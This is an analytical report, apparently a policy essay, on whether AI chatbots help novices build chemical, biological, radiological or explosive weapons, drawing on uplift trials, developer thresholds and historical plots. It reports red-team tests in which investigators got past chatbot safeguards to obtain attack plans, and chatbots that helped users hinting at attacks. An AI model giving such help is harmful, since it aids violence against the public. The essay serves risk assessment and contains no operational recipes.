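SecureBio's scientists also doubt that a novice's inexperience protects the public for long. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the internet group completed a core task that people normally learn from a mentor and that the researchers had expected to be harder. But completing one task is much easier than completing the full sequence, which 71 of the 76 people in that group did not do.

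### Waiting for a trial of newer models

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices with 2026 models, partly for practical reasons. One of the people who helped to run the 2025 trial works at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI. METR (2026) puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million and says it took four people more than a year. Developers released four new leading models during the trial. METR recommends running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release. It thinks finding people who can organise them is a bigger obstacle than money.

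After learning the 2025 result, forecasters expected little change if the study were repeated. Their median prediction was that 7 percent of the AI group would complete the core sequence in 2026, rising to 11 percent by 2030. They made these predictions before SecureBio and RAND published their reanalysis, and they may have overcorrected because they had just seen their earlier, bolder forecasts fail.

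Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how a much stronger result would change the chance of a disastrous human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one from a laboratory accident. The forecasters had put that chance at 0.3 percent. Their median estimate rose to 0.7 percent when they were asked to imagine a trial in which 25 percent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 percent without. A fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled their estimate, which suggests they think other obstacles, or a shortage of people who want to try, would still prevent most of the risk. These estimates are informed opinion, and the same forecasters had misjudged the actual trial's results.

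### Larger effects on paper

Experiments done entirely on a computer have found much larger gains from AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices sets of hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which expert scores were available, out of eight sets in total.

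Participants in both this study and the laboratory trial used models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, so better AI is unlikely to explain the gap between 4.16 and 1.42. The difference between the tasks probably explains it. A novice can succeed on a written question by copying out a model's answer, but in the laboratory the novice still has to carry out the work after getting the answer.

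The figure of 4.16 has weaknesses. Accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, so the novices without AI must have averaged below 24 percent, and a low starting score makes a large multiple easier to reach. Ten of the 57 people produced all the answers to the multiple-choice and short written problems, so the result depends heavily on how those ten worked. A few participants also found some of the questions online. These problems are unlikely to explain the entire effect. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review this literature and agree that AI has mainly helped with digital tasks. They advise against comparing effect sizes directly across such different kinds of study.

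In Zhang and colleagues, the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. People asked the wrong questions or overruled correct answers. This closely matches the laboratory trial, where 40 percent of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and heavier users did no better than light ones. Islamic State's trainers seem to have noticed the same problem when they coached Boko Haram's commanders in how to use a chatbot. If novices get better at using AI, its effect could grow without any improvement in the models.

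Other researchers have asked novices to plan an attack and experts to grade the plan. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such study, by Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The 527 participants had little or no training in the relevant science. Some used an unreleased model, and others used only ordinary search. The graders did not know which plans had involved the model.

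Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically reliable and amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale. The improvement also had to appear both when people planned with the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard. The standard is strict enough that the model could help without meeting it, and the chemical plans improved in some practical respects when people revised them.

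Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller planning trial of Beam, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run). Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten with Beam and ten with a rival open model, Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85 percent of that group's total.

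Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The scores of zero support that, but the trial had no internet-only group, so it can't measure uplift as companies usually define it. The high scorer also matters more than the company suggests. An attack needs only one capable person, so if one novice in ten can get far with a model, the average and median are the wrong measures of risk. Ten people are too few to tell whether the high scorer was unusually able, unusually lucky or just better at asking questions.

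### What the developers have decided

Companies have to decide whether to release a model before anyone can run an eight-week trial, so they rely heavily on written tests. Companies used to find the results reassuring because models scored lower than experts, but that has changed. When Reflection AI gave 13 open models a set of questions about laboratory work on human pathogens, every model scored at least 48 percent, while experts scored 31 percent. Such a score can't show that a model is safe, but it doesn't settle whether the model is dangerous either, because models that beat experts on written tests had made little measurable difference to novices in the laboratory.

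Anthropic uses two thresholds, a lower one for help with chemical and biological weapons of known types and a higher one for help with novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treats the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that tests of this kind would give warning of a sudden jump in ability.

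The lower threshold is more relevant to amateurs, since nearly all the builders in the historical cases were trying to copy something that already existed. Anthropic's decision to treat Opus 5.5 as having reached it is compatible with a trial in which AI users did no better, because the trial tested models more than a year older and a company can reasonably add safeguards before it has proof that they are needed. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's internal trials with novices found notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, and that this contributed to stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Those were also planning exercises, and trials of that type had often involved only eight to ten people.

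In response to its radiological result, Amazon trained the model against the kinds of requests that had produced it and updated its filters. Gupta and colleagues report that the model no longer crossed the threshold in a second round of tests.

Reflection AI rated Beam's biological and chemical risk as "Limited", meaning that the model adds nothing material to what comparable open models already offer. This standard is more permissive than Anthropic's. A series of open models, each only slightly more helpful than the last, could all earn the same rating while the help available to an amateur grew a great deal over several years. Open release also can't be undone, so METR's plan to test after release and then tighten the safeguards works only for models that stay on a company's own computers. Reflection says it has begun early work on laboratory trials for its more capable models.

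### What a usable answer is worth

Some tests look only at whether a chatbot will answer. In 2026 Tech Against Terrorism put more than 2,300 requests, based on terrorists' actual requests, to 27 models. DW reports that 32 percent of the requests produced "genuinely usable" information. The group's press release, *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, adds that the testers used simple, single questions, and that open models stripped of their safety controls complied almost every time.

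The figure of a third is an average over many models. An attacker could probably get well over a third of the questions answered, because he can try several models and keep the one that answers the most, or download an open model without controls.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal matters for Congress, went further and covertly tested whether widely used chatbots would produce complete plans. It described the tests in *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) names the chatbots as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) says the investigators got past the safeguards on all four and obtained plans for building an explosive device and attacking the electrical grid.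 Each plan took less than 12 hours and the attacks were "verified, feasible", according to GAO's summary as reported in *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

These are good tests of the companies' safeguards, which did badly. They are much weaker evidence about uplift, although Tech Against Terrorism uses that word for its own result. Bomb manuals were already easy to find in 1997, so to learn what the chatbots added, a second team would have to spend the same 12 hours with an ordinary search engine. The same experts would then have to compare the plans without knowing which team wrote them. Amazon's study made that comparison, though not for conventional explosives, and found a material difference in one of four fields.

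A plan also has to work in practice. An expert who rates an answer as usable can tell that it is right and knows what to do next. A beginner may know neither, and he still needs materials, skill and time. In the laboratory trial, every AI user had free equipment and supplies and eight weeks of answers from models without their usual filters, but 73 of the 77 did not complete the core sequence.

Amazon's graders drew much the same distinction. In the chemical part of the study, they rated the model's teaching as equal to or better than an expert's in 69 percent of cases. But when two panels estimated how likely the resulting plans were to end with someone delivering a weapon, the more sceptical panel's averages were 11 percent for chemical plans, 7 percent for biological plans and 23 percent for radiological plans. These are expert estimates, since nobody carried out the plans. They may be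 too high for beginners, because experts who forecast the laboratory trial expected far more novices to succeed than did.

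## What limited the builders, compared across the cases

The organisers of the 2025 laboratory trial supplied the materials and fixed the time, so the novices' failures were due to their limited knowledge and skill. Real attempts to build weapons had no such controls. Evidence of what limited them comes from courts, inquiries, analysts and participants, and it often covers only one or two of the four limits.

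In the table, "limiting" means that such a source gives good evidence that a shortage held the builder back. "Not limiting" means that he evidently had enough for what he attempted. "Unknown" covers everything else, including limits that nobody tested. The table omits the 2025 attacks because too little is public about what the attackers could do before they consulted a chatbot.

| Case | Explicit knowledge | Tacit knowledge | Materials | Time | Outcome |
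|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore physicists, nuclear, 1964–67 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not limiting | Paper design of disputed quality |
| Princeton student, nuclear, 1976 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Not limiting | Paper design, never officially assessed |
| David Hahn, reactor, 1994 | Not limiting | Unknown | Limiting | Unknown | Contaminated shed, no reactor |
| Dhiren Barot, radiological plan, 2004 | Unknown | Unknown | Limiting | Limiting | Arrested, no device |
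| James Cummings, radiological, 2008 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Shot by his wife, no device |
| Aum Shinrikyo, biological, 1990–95 | Not limiting | Limiting | Limiting | Unknown | No known casualties |
| Aum Shinrikyo, chemical, 1993–95 | Not limiting | Limiting | Not limiting | Limiting | 13 killed in Tokyo, 8 in Matsumoto |
| London, 7 July 2005, bombs | Not limiting | Not limiting | Not limiting | Not limiting | 52 killed |
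| London, 21 July 2005, bombs | Unknown | Limiting | Not limiting | Unknown | Devices failed |
| London and Glasgow, 2007, car bombs | Unknown | Limiting | Unknown | Unknown | Bombs failed, one attacker died |
| Times Square, 2010, car bomb | Unknown | Limiting | Limiting | Unknown | Device failed |
| Texas, 2011, bomb | Unknown | Unknown | Limiting | Limiting | Arrested, no device |
| Oslo, 2011, van bomb | Not limiting | Not limiting | Not limiting | Not limiting | 8 killed by the bomb |

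None of the thirteen cells in the explicit knowledge column is "limiting", but eight are unknown, so the column does not give a clear answer. No inquiry, court or analyst has concluded that better text would have turned any of these failures into a success, but for most of the failures, nobody has shown that the builder's text was good enough either.

Every factor is rated "not limiting" for a builder who did what he set out to do, even if he came close to failing. Norway's commission thought Breivik probably could not have finished his bomb without credit cards, so materials came close to limiting him despite their "not limiting" rating.

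### The disputed cells

Danzig's team wrote that Aum Shinrikyo had hardly any difficulty getting the materials its leaders wanted, while Bleek thinks it probably never had a dangerous organism. Ackerman and Jacome (2018), in *WMD Terrorism*, are closer to Bleek, and partly blame the biological failures on what the sect had managed to obtain. Both accounts may be right, because the sect could buy most things, but its staff may not have been able to tell that what they had was useless. In that case, the lack of usable material was partly due to a lack of skill. Counter Extremism Project's *CBRN Terrorism* points out that the sect also could not buy a ready-made capability on the black market.

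The London attempt of 21 July 2005 is harder to classify. The table lists a lack of tacit knowledge as the limit, because the training of Ibrahim, the ringleader, had been short and hurried. But Rauf, al-Qaeda's go-between, helped the 7 July group by phone and in typed messages, and anything that can be typed in a message is explicit knowledge. Ibrahim may have lacked only a few sentences that were missing from his manual. If so, the "unknown" under explicit knowledge should be "limiting", the only such mark in the column.

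Najibullah Zazi, who plotted to attack the New York transit system in 2009, was exposed partly because he asked for help. He had taken explosives training with al-Qaeda in Pakistan and emailed himself nine pages of notes. The FBI's director said that the training had given him the capability to set off a bomb. Mueller and Stewart (2015), in *Terrorism, counterterrorism, and the Internet*, call this a substantial overstatement, because Zazi still could not work out what to do and wrote to a contact overseas several times, more urgently each time. Intelligence services had long been watching the address he wrote to. Rauf had credited the same kind of contact with the success of the 7 July bombings.

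In the Times Square case, Mueller and Stewart suggest that Shahzad could not easily buy the materials he wanted, which would mean that materials limited him. They also call the attempt incredibly inept. A more skilled builder might have coped with the same shortage, so the two "limiting" marks in that row may describe one problem.

### The pattern by type of weapon

Fissile material was the main constraint in the nuclear cases, though the table hardly shows this because the two design exercises never reached the point of needing any. The argument depends instead on the cost of producing fissile material and on states' control of it. The radiological cases add little, since Hahn was trying to build a reactor and Barot had barely started.

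In biology the main obstacle was practice, at least for Aum Shinrikyo. The anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001 are consistent with this. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) treats them as the one outstanding exception in 25 years of mostly inconsequential attempts. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a government anthrax researcher, had sent them, but he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the sender was already trained, and Ackerman and Jacome attribute the quality of the anthrax to both his expertise and his access. But he had the organism and a laboratory as well as the skill, so his case can't show which of these an outsider would miss most.

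For chemical weapons, what limited the builders depended on scale. *CBRN Terrorism*, an overview of the field, explains that a weapon generally becomes harder to make or acquire as its intended effects grow. Aum Shinrikyo used the same published literature in its laboratory and its factory, but succeeded only in the laboratory.

Most of the failed bombers had too little practice, or nobody to ask. Breivik is the clearest case of a patient individual succeeding with text and supplies, so text is not always useless without a teacher. The two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013, killing three people, may be another. Mueller and Stewart report that the brothers worked from an article in an al-Qaeda magazine, but federal prosecutors argued in a 2014 court filing that they would have had trouble building the devices without training or help, which makes Boston the weaker example. Training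 is not always enough either, since Shahzad was trained and still failed.

### What the POICN database adds

The thirteen cases were chosen because people wrote a lot about them, so they may not be typical. The best check for unconventional weapons is POICN (Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-State Actors), a database that START compiles entirely from public sources. It covers ideologically motivated events since 1990 and leaves out ordinary explosives, so it can't be used to test the pattern for bombs.

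*A Global Picture of Non-State Actors and CBRN* (Ackerman, Binder and Iarocci, 2014) defines the database's three levels of event. A "plot" is anything from a group discussing a weapon to a failed attempt to acquire one, "possession" means having an agent without using it, and an "attack" means using it. The coders also grade how far the reports of each event can be trusted. *From Factors to Actors* (Breiger, Pinson and Ackerman, 2016) explains that the coders set aside sources they judge incompetent or biased, then count the independent sources that remain. An event with only one such source gets the lowest grade. The top grade requires three sources, or two with opposing biases, and just over half of the 534 events then in the database had received it.

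*Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) describes a later edition with 593 events up to 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Binder's percentages imply that about half of the chemical events reached an attack or attempt, compared with about a fifth of the biological ones. Only 3 percent of all events concerned nuclear material, and these were attempts to acquire it. This matches the order in the table, with chemical weapons the most achievable. But the figures don't show why the other plots stopped, and a plot that police ended counts the same as one that failed for lack of skill.

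Carrying out an attack is also a weak measure of a builder's success. National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) concludes from an earlier edition that chemical terrorism is achievable "at least at a nominal level" by many violent actors, but could confirm deaths in only about 12 percent of chemical attacks. Fewer than a dozen perpetrators caused most of the casualties. Binder counts 546 known deaths from all the unconventional weapons combined over 35 years, about three times the toll of the Oklahoma City bomb.

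The trend in events is some of the best evidence that information was not the limit. Binder finds that events have generally declined since about 2000, apart from surges such as the Islamic State's campaign of 2014 to 2017, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten. Over the same period, far more people gained internet access. If a lack of information had been holding back many would-be attackers, the number of events should have risen. But police work also intensified after September 2001, which may have hidden such an effect. The data end in June 2024, too early to say much about chatbots.

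The evidence on skill is mixed. The National Academies cite a related database of individual perpetrators, in which better-educated people were more likely to succeed in using a chemical or biological agent. But Binder, who describes the current version of that database, could not find the education of 393 of its 541 people, and reporters are probably more likely to mention a doctorate than the lack of one. He also identifies 12 individuals whose attacks each killed at least five people, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 were criminals without an ideology, and only one was known to have an advanced education. Killing several people with a crude agent evidently doesn't require much schooling, so these cases are evidence against skill being the limit for every kind of chemical or biological attack.

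The database also mostly covers people who were not amateurs. Formal groups account for 64 percent of events and individuals for 14 percent, and at least 122 of the 284 attacks took place amid an insurgency. An average over such different actors can mislead. Breiger and colleagues found that in 175 well-documented events, religious extremism was associated with a lower chance of possessing a weapon as opposed to only pursuing one, but in one cluster of events in South Asia the chance was higher. An average effect of better information could hide similar differences.

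### Lone actors and small cells

*An Army of One* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2014) used POICN and a database of radiological and nuclear actors to compare lone actors and autonomous cells with formal organisations. It found that the plots of lone actors and cells were cruder, smaller and less frequent. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors* reports figures from a talk by Pinson on 458 events between 1990 and 2011. Lone actors and cells made up 14 percent of the perpetrators, and 51 percent of their events ended in an attack, compared with 42 percent for organisations.

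People with less money and fewer colleagues probably didn't find these weapons easier to build. There were only about 64 such events, so a gap of nine percentage points could easily be chance. The count also misses some failures, because a person who plots alone and gives up has no accomplice to betray him. The most interesting explanation is Ackerman and Pinson's finding that lone actors and cells largely fit their ambitions to their capabilities, so they often succeed at what they attempt.

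If that is right, a high completion rate doesn't show that builders had all the knowledge they could have used. Lack of knowledge or skill may have limited their choice of weapon. Someone who settles for a crude poison because he can't imagine making anything more harmful will appear in the database as a success.

### Mueller's American cases

The political scientist John Mueller edited a collection of case studies of Islamist extremist plots against the United States after September 2001. Mueller and Stewart used 61 of these cases to assess what difference the internet had made. They left out people who went abroad to fight, and plots that the authorities disrupted too early to bring terrorism charges. They concluded that the internet had helped in some respects but had "scarcely ever been necessary".

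Much of their evidence for this is not about building weapons. Plotters could have learned about American foreign policy from the evening news and found a recruiting office in the phone book. They report that, except in Boston, no one in their cases learned enough from the internet to build a bomb successfully. In an earlier article, *Hapless, Disorganized, and Irrational*, Mueller and Stewart (2013) counted 52 cases before Boston in which no one had assembled and detonated a bomb. In ten of those, FBI informants had supplied fake bombs.

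These results show that the available text was rarely enough, but they do not rule out that better text would have helped. Mueller and Stewart stress how bad the text was, citing Kenney's finding that online material was full of errors and Stenersen's judgement that some of it was "utter nonsense". If they are right, reliable instructions were scarce, and the failures are partly evidence that information was a limit. But they also argue that even valid instructions often leave a beginner needing a teacher, and Zazi still needed help after his training.

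Many of the others failed because they ran out of time. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) studied 176 unsuccessful plots against American targets over 25 years and found that ordinary police work and domestic intelligence stopped most of them. Because he left out successful plots, his study can't show what the successful attackers had that the others lacked.

### How much the missing people matter

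The POICN data must be missing nearly everyone who took an early step toward a chemical weapon and went no further. POICN's coders have a category for signs of interest that fall short of a plot, such as the discovery of a weapons manual. The National Academies report only 11 such cases for chemical weapons, alongside about 400 incidents, roughly half of which ended in use. Those figures would mean that people used chemical weapons about 18 times as often as they took some early step and stopped, which is hard to believe because more people normally consider a project than start it, and more start it than finish.

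The share of events that ended in an attack also varies too much between ideologies to reflect technical difficulty. In Binder's figures, all 22 events involving anti-abortion activists ended in an attack, but only 2 of the 22 involving the right wing did. Most likely the police and the press learned of the two groups' plots at different stages. Location also affects the counts, and Binder attributes the large number of American perpetrators mainly to the openness of American courts.

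This bias distorts the explicit knowledge column most, because people who can't find or follow instructions are unlikely to end up in court, unlike those who try to buy a controlled chemical or whose device fails in public. The table therefore supports only the claim that a lack of information rarely seems to have stopped people who had already made some progress, not that it stopped few people overall.

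Comparisons between builders who all made some progress are more reliable. The existence of people who gave up early can't account for why Aum Shinrikyo's chemists killed people and its biologists didn't, or why one July group succeeded and the other failed. The argument about fissile material also holds, because it doesn't depend on counting plots.

### Whether they wanted such weapons

Unconventional attacks may be rare because few terrorists want to carry them out. Brookings' *Countering Terrorism* (2016) cites a catalogue of nearly 157,000 terrorist attacks since 1970. POICN lists 284 attacks, or about two for every thousand in that catalogue, though it covers a partly different period. *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2019) notes that modern terrorists use guns and bombs almost exclusively, and argues that a group's goals and size explain its choice of weapon.

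The National Academies list several reasons to avoid unconventional weapons. Guns and bombs are usually enough, and an unconventional weapon may revolt supporters, provoke government retaliation, or poison its builders. The list also includes the belief that such a weapon is too difficult to develop, so motivation is not fully separate from difficulty as an explanation. Some people aren't interested because the work looks too hard, and they might become interested if it looked easier.

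Radiological weapons provide the best evidence that low interest limited builders in its own right. Ackerman and Jacome count close to 400 incidents between 1990 and 2010 in which dangerous radioactive material left official control, but only one radiological incident in the POICN database from 2012 until they wrote in 2018. They think radiological attacks are uncommon because they are less lethal and less visibly violent than the alternatives. They also note that lost material seldom reaches anyone who wants it for a weapon, so a plotter may find it harder to get than the number of losses suggests.

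Low interest is a good explanation for why so few groups tried to get these weapons, but the poor results of the determined ones point to technical and organisational limits. Aum Shinrikyo tried for five years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* describes al-Qaeda's attempt to obtain anthrax in Afghanistan as mildly serious, badly executed and without result. The Islamic State used chemical weapons repeatedly and held territory, which *Assessing Chemical Weapon Factors* (Lucey, 2021) considers one of the main things that make a chemical programme more likely. Even so, Ackerman and Jacome find no unequivocal case of a non-state group using a weapon of mass destruction, by which they mean one whose effects exceed those of all but the largest conventional attacks.

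People who started and then changed their minds could show how the two explanations interact. In 12 of the 32 abandoned plots Binder knows of, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. An Islamic State cell in Sydney in 2017 dropped a chemical plan, tried and failed to get a bomb onto an aircraft, and then returned to a chemical plan before the police stopped it. The cell had evidently not lost interest in chemical weapons when it dropped the first plan. Binder suspects that many successful conventional attackers also considered an unconventional weapon first, but nobody has studied how many did or why they gave it up.

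## What the record implies for AI systems that answer questions

The builders in the historical cases learned from manuals, websites, training camps and a few correspondents. An AI system that answers questions could increase the danger from such people in four ways. More people might begin, fewer might give up, the system's advice might replace a teacher, or the work might go faster and leave the police less time to intervene. Evidence about one of these effects is of little use in judging the others.

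### Four ways answers could raise the risk

Someone who wants a weapon but has no idea where to start lacks explicit knowledge, and the record of plots misses such people. A chatbot might get them started. The main reason for doubt is that few people seem to want such weapons, even among those able to make them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. That is reassuring about biologists, but less so about people who already want to kill and know no biology. Good evidence that chatbots are getting such people started would be a rise in attempts at unconventional weapons by people with no relevant background, without a similar rise in knife and gun attacks.

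The second route concerns people who have begun. Some stop because they lack a piece of explicit knowledge, and others because they lose their resolve, which is part of the time limit. A chatbot can encourage a discouraged user or try to talk him out of continuing. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten leading chatbots with questions that hinted at a planned attack. ASIS International reports that eight helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in all of its responses and Meta AI in 97 percent, while Anthropic's Claude discouraged the user in 76 percent. The effect on people who might give up could therefore depend heavily on which chatbot they use.

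The testers were not real plotters, so nobody knows whether the discouragement would have worked. The AI companies could find out more by checking their logs to see whether users who were refused came back, rephrased the question or stopped writing. More persistence might also lead to more arrests, because someone who would have given up at home may now reach the stage of buying materials, where a supplier can report him.

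If an AI system's advice can replace a teacher, a lack of tacit knowledge will hold builders back less. This could be the most important effect, because a lack of skill explains more of the known failures than a lack of written information does. A single chat log could be strong evidence of it if an untrained builder described a failure, received a diagnosis and then succeeded. A trial could also test for it by comparing novices using an AI system with novices taught by a human coach. The 2025 laboratory trial had no coached group, so it can't show how much of a teacher's work the AI did.

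Faster work loosens the time limit. The National Institute of Justice found that terrorists' preparations generally began less than six months before the attack, but the range is wide. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) cites 272 American cases for which researchers could date the planning. Planning took 20 days or less in a quarter of them and 286 days or more in another quarter. Saving a few weeks matters far more to slow plotters, because the police have longer to find them.

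Suppose, with invented numbers, that the police have a 10 percent chance of discovering a plot each month. A builder who needs nine months has a 39 percent chance of finishing undiscovered, and one who needs six months has a 53 percent chance. The faster builder is over a third more likely to finish, even though both are capable of the same things. To detect this effect, researchers would have to compare the time from first research to finished device among similar builders with and without AI. James Zhang thinks AI may already be shortening attackers' timelines, but he cites experts who found a model useful for researching faster and more broadly, which is weaker evidence than dates from real plots.

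### The case that little will change

Sceptics point out that bomb instructions were already plentiful in American libraries and on websites in 1997, and that unconventional attacks did not become more common as the internet spread. They argue that a chatbot gives people another way to reach much the same text, but doesn't supply fissile material, a workshop, money or hands-on practice. On this view, making information easier to get would do almost nothing to help amateurs build weapons.

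*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of a biological attack beyond what the internet already allowed. It also concluded that nobody had a detailed model of how better access to information would lead to harm. The first conclusion is about chatbots that are now two years old, but the second is still largely true.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes, has given the argument stronger support. According to George Mason University (2024), where she teaches, she thinks that policy experts wrongly apply ideas from nuclear weapons to biological ones, because the main challenge in a nuclear programme is getting scarce materials, while in a biological programme it is getting the necessary knowledge. Much of the knowledge she has in mind is tacit, so her view does not by itself show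 that information was the binding constraint.

Ouagrham-Gormley's best examples in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* come from the Soviet Union. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the factory needed five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took years of further experiments, and the result still differed from the original. Another facility was also unable to produce a Soviet smallpox weapon until the weapon's designers came to the site.

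This comparison has fewer confounding factors than most of the amateur cases. The factory had the text, the material and state backing, and it had no police to fear, but it lacked the designers' know-how.

Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to one person, who may not be aware of a habit that makes an experiment work. Some belongs to a team, and much of that is lost when the team breaks up. More of it is in an organisation's routines. She argues that instructions from an AI system are explicit knowledge like any other. A beginner can't tell whether they are right, and even correct ones need adjusting to local equipment and conditions. Experts can judge them better but still have to test them in a laboratory. She adds that most assessments of AI look only at the first stage of making a weapon, although each later stage needs different skills.

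The Soviet cases have the same weakness as the histories of nuclear programmes, because an amateur who would settle for far less than a state wants might need only a fraction of this knowledge. The factory also succeeded once the right people arrived. How far AI undermines her argument therefore depends on how much of the visitors' help required their physical presence.

### The case that tacit knowledge is overrated

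In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for the think tank RAND, Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, they define tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people can't easily put into words. Under that definition, knowledge stops being tacit once a model puts it into words. Brent and McKelvey break what looks like a single skill into separate capabilities and ask whether a model could describe each one.

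"Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk" (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) uses Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training and no teacher, as its main historical example. It asserts that the operations he described were easily more complex than those used in laboratory work with animal viruses. Brent and McKelvey also held long dialogues with three AI models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recreating a live virus.

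Other work supports the idea that models can put some know-how into words. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes models that infer what experts know from their decisions and write it down in a form that can help novices. This method addresses Polanyi's problem directly because the experts don't have to explain themselves, though the paper isn't about weapons. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, also expects models to substitute for some knowledge that used to take decades of experience to acquire.

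Breivik's case is strong evidence against the claim that a builder needs a teacher, but weak evidence against the claim that he needs practice. According to the commentary, his notes describe repeated troubleshooting and choices that the written instructions did not settle. His case also involved chemistry, and a simpler biological task can still be harder to learn if its results are hard to see.

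In their dialogues with 2024 models, Brent and McKelvey got guidance they considered accurate, yet many novices using newer models in the 2025 trial ended up with plans that could not have worked. Perhaps the two researchers asked better questions and recognised good answers, which Ouagrham-Gormley says beginners can't do. Developers can reduce this dependence on the user's skill by building models that prompt the user for the right information and correct misunderstandings.

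Some tacit knowledge may be impossible to put into words, as Ouagrham-Gormley argues, but a determined person may still be able to rediscover enough of it by trial and error, as Breivik did. AI changes how many failures that takes. Neither the Soviet history nor the dialogues measure this effect, which could differ a great deal between a small bomb and a biological weapon.

### Whether history is still a guide

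Unlike a manual, an AI system can examine a photograph of a failed experiment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, notes that such systems can give tailored advice in real time by video and audio. They can also provide some of the practical expertise that people usually build up in a laboratory. In one test, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of the experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model, though wrong more often than right, scored 43.8 percent on the test, against 22.1 percent for virologists answering in their own specialities.

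Newer systems also work as agents, planning and carrying out tasks in many steps with other software or machines. Chan and colleagues describe one that helped junior researchers edit genes successfully, and others that directed laboratory robots. A robot would remove the need for manual skill, but the amateur would have to own one or persuade a company to let him use one, so he would be short of materials instead of skill. Hiebert, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What's the Real Risk?*, quotes McKelvey and RAND's president, Jason Matheny, among others, who reply that barriers such as access to laboratories are "falling apart" too.

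The need for demonstration may be the next obstacle to weaken. Novices studied by Hong and colleagues preferred YouTube to any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that models might help beginners more through augmented reality, which overlays guidance on what the user sees. That would make AI help more like in-person teaching in a lab.

Correspondence with an expert is a better precedent than a manual for an AI system that answers questions. Khan, Zazi and Shahzad could all consult someone at a distance, and only Khan's group succeeded. But all three men had first trained in person, so their cases don't show how an untrained person would do with the same help. A chatbot is also available at any hour, unlike most human correspondents.

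The record is still a good guide to the constraints that AI systems' answers don't remove. States still control nearly all the fissile material, and a supplier can still report a strange order, whether a person or an AI system placed it. The record is much less useful for estimating how long a beginner needs to learn, and experiments on that may be out of date by the time they are published.

### Small probabilities and large harms

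Even if the sceptics are right that AI hardly changes the chance of a disaster, it might still be worth acting. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. The expected toll would rise by 100 deaths a year, compared with an average of about 16 known deaths a year from unconventional attacks in the POICN database.

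The historical record could not reveal such a change, because thirty-five years without a disaster would be more than 99 percent likely at either level of risk. The absence of disasters is therefore good evidence that attacks are not frequent, but it is almost no help in estimating the risk of very rare ones.

This argument applies mainly to biological weapons that could spread from person to person, and hardly at all to car bombs. It also depends on how much AI adds to the chance of an attack, which nobody knows. If AI adds only one chance in ten million, the same calculation gives a tenth of a death a year, and the money would save more lives elsewhere.

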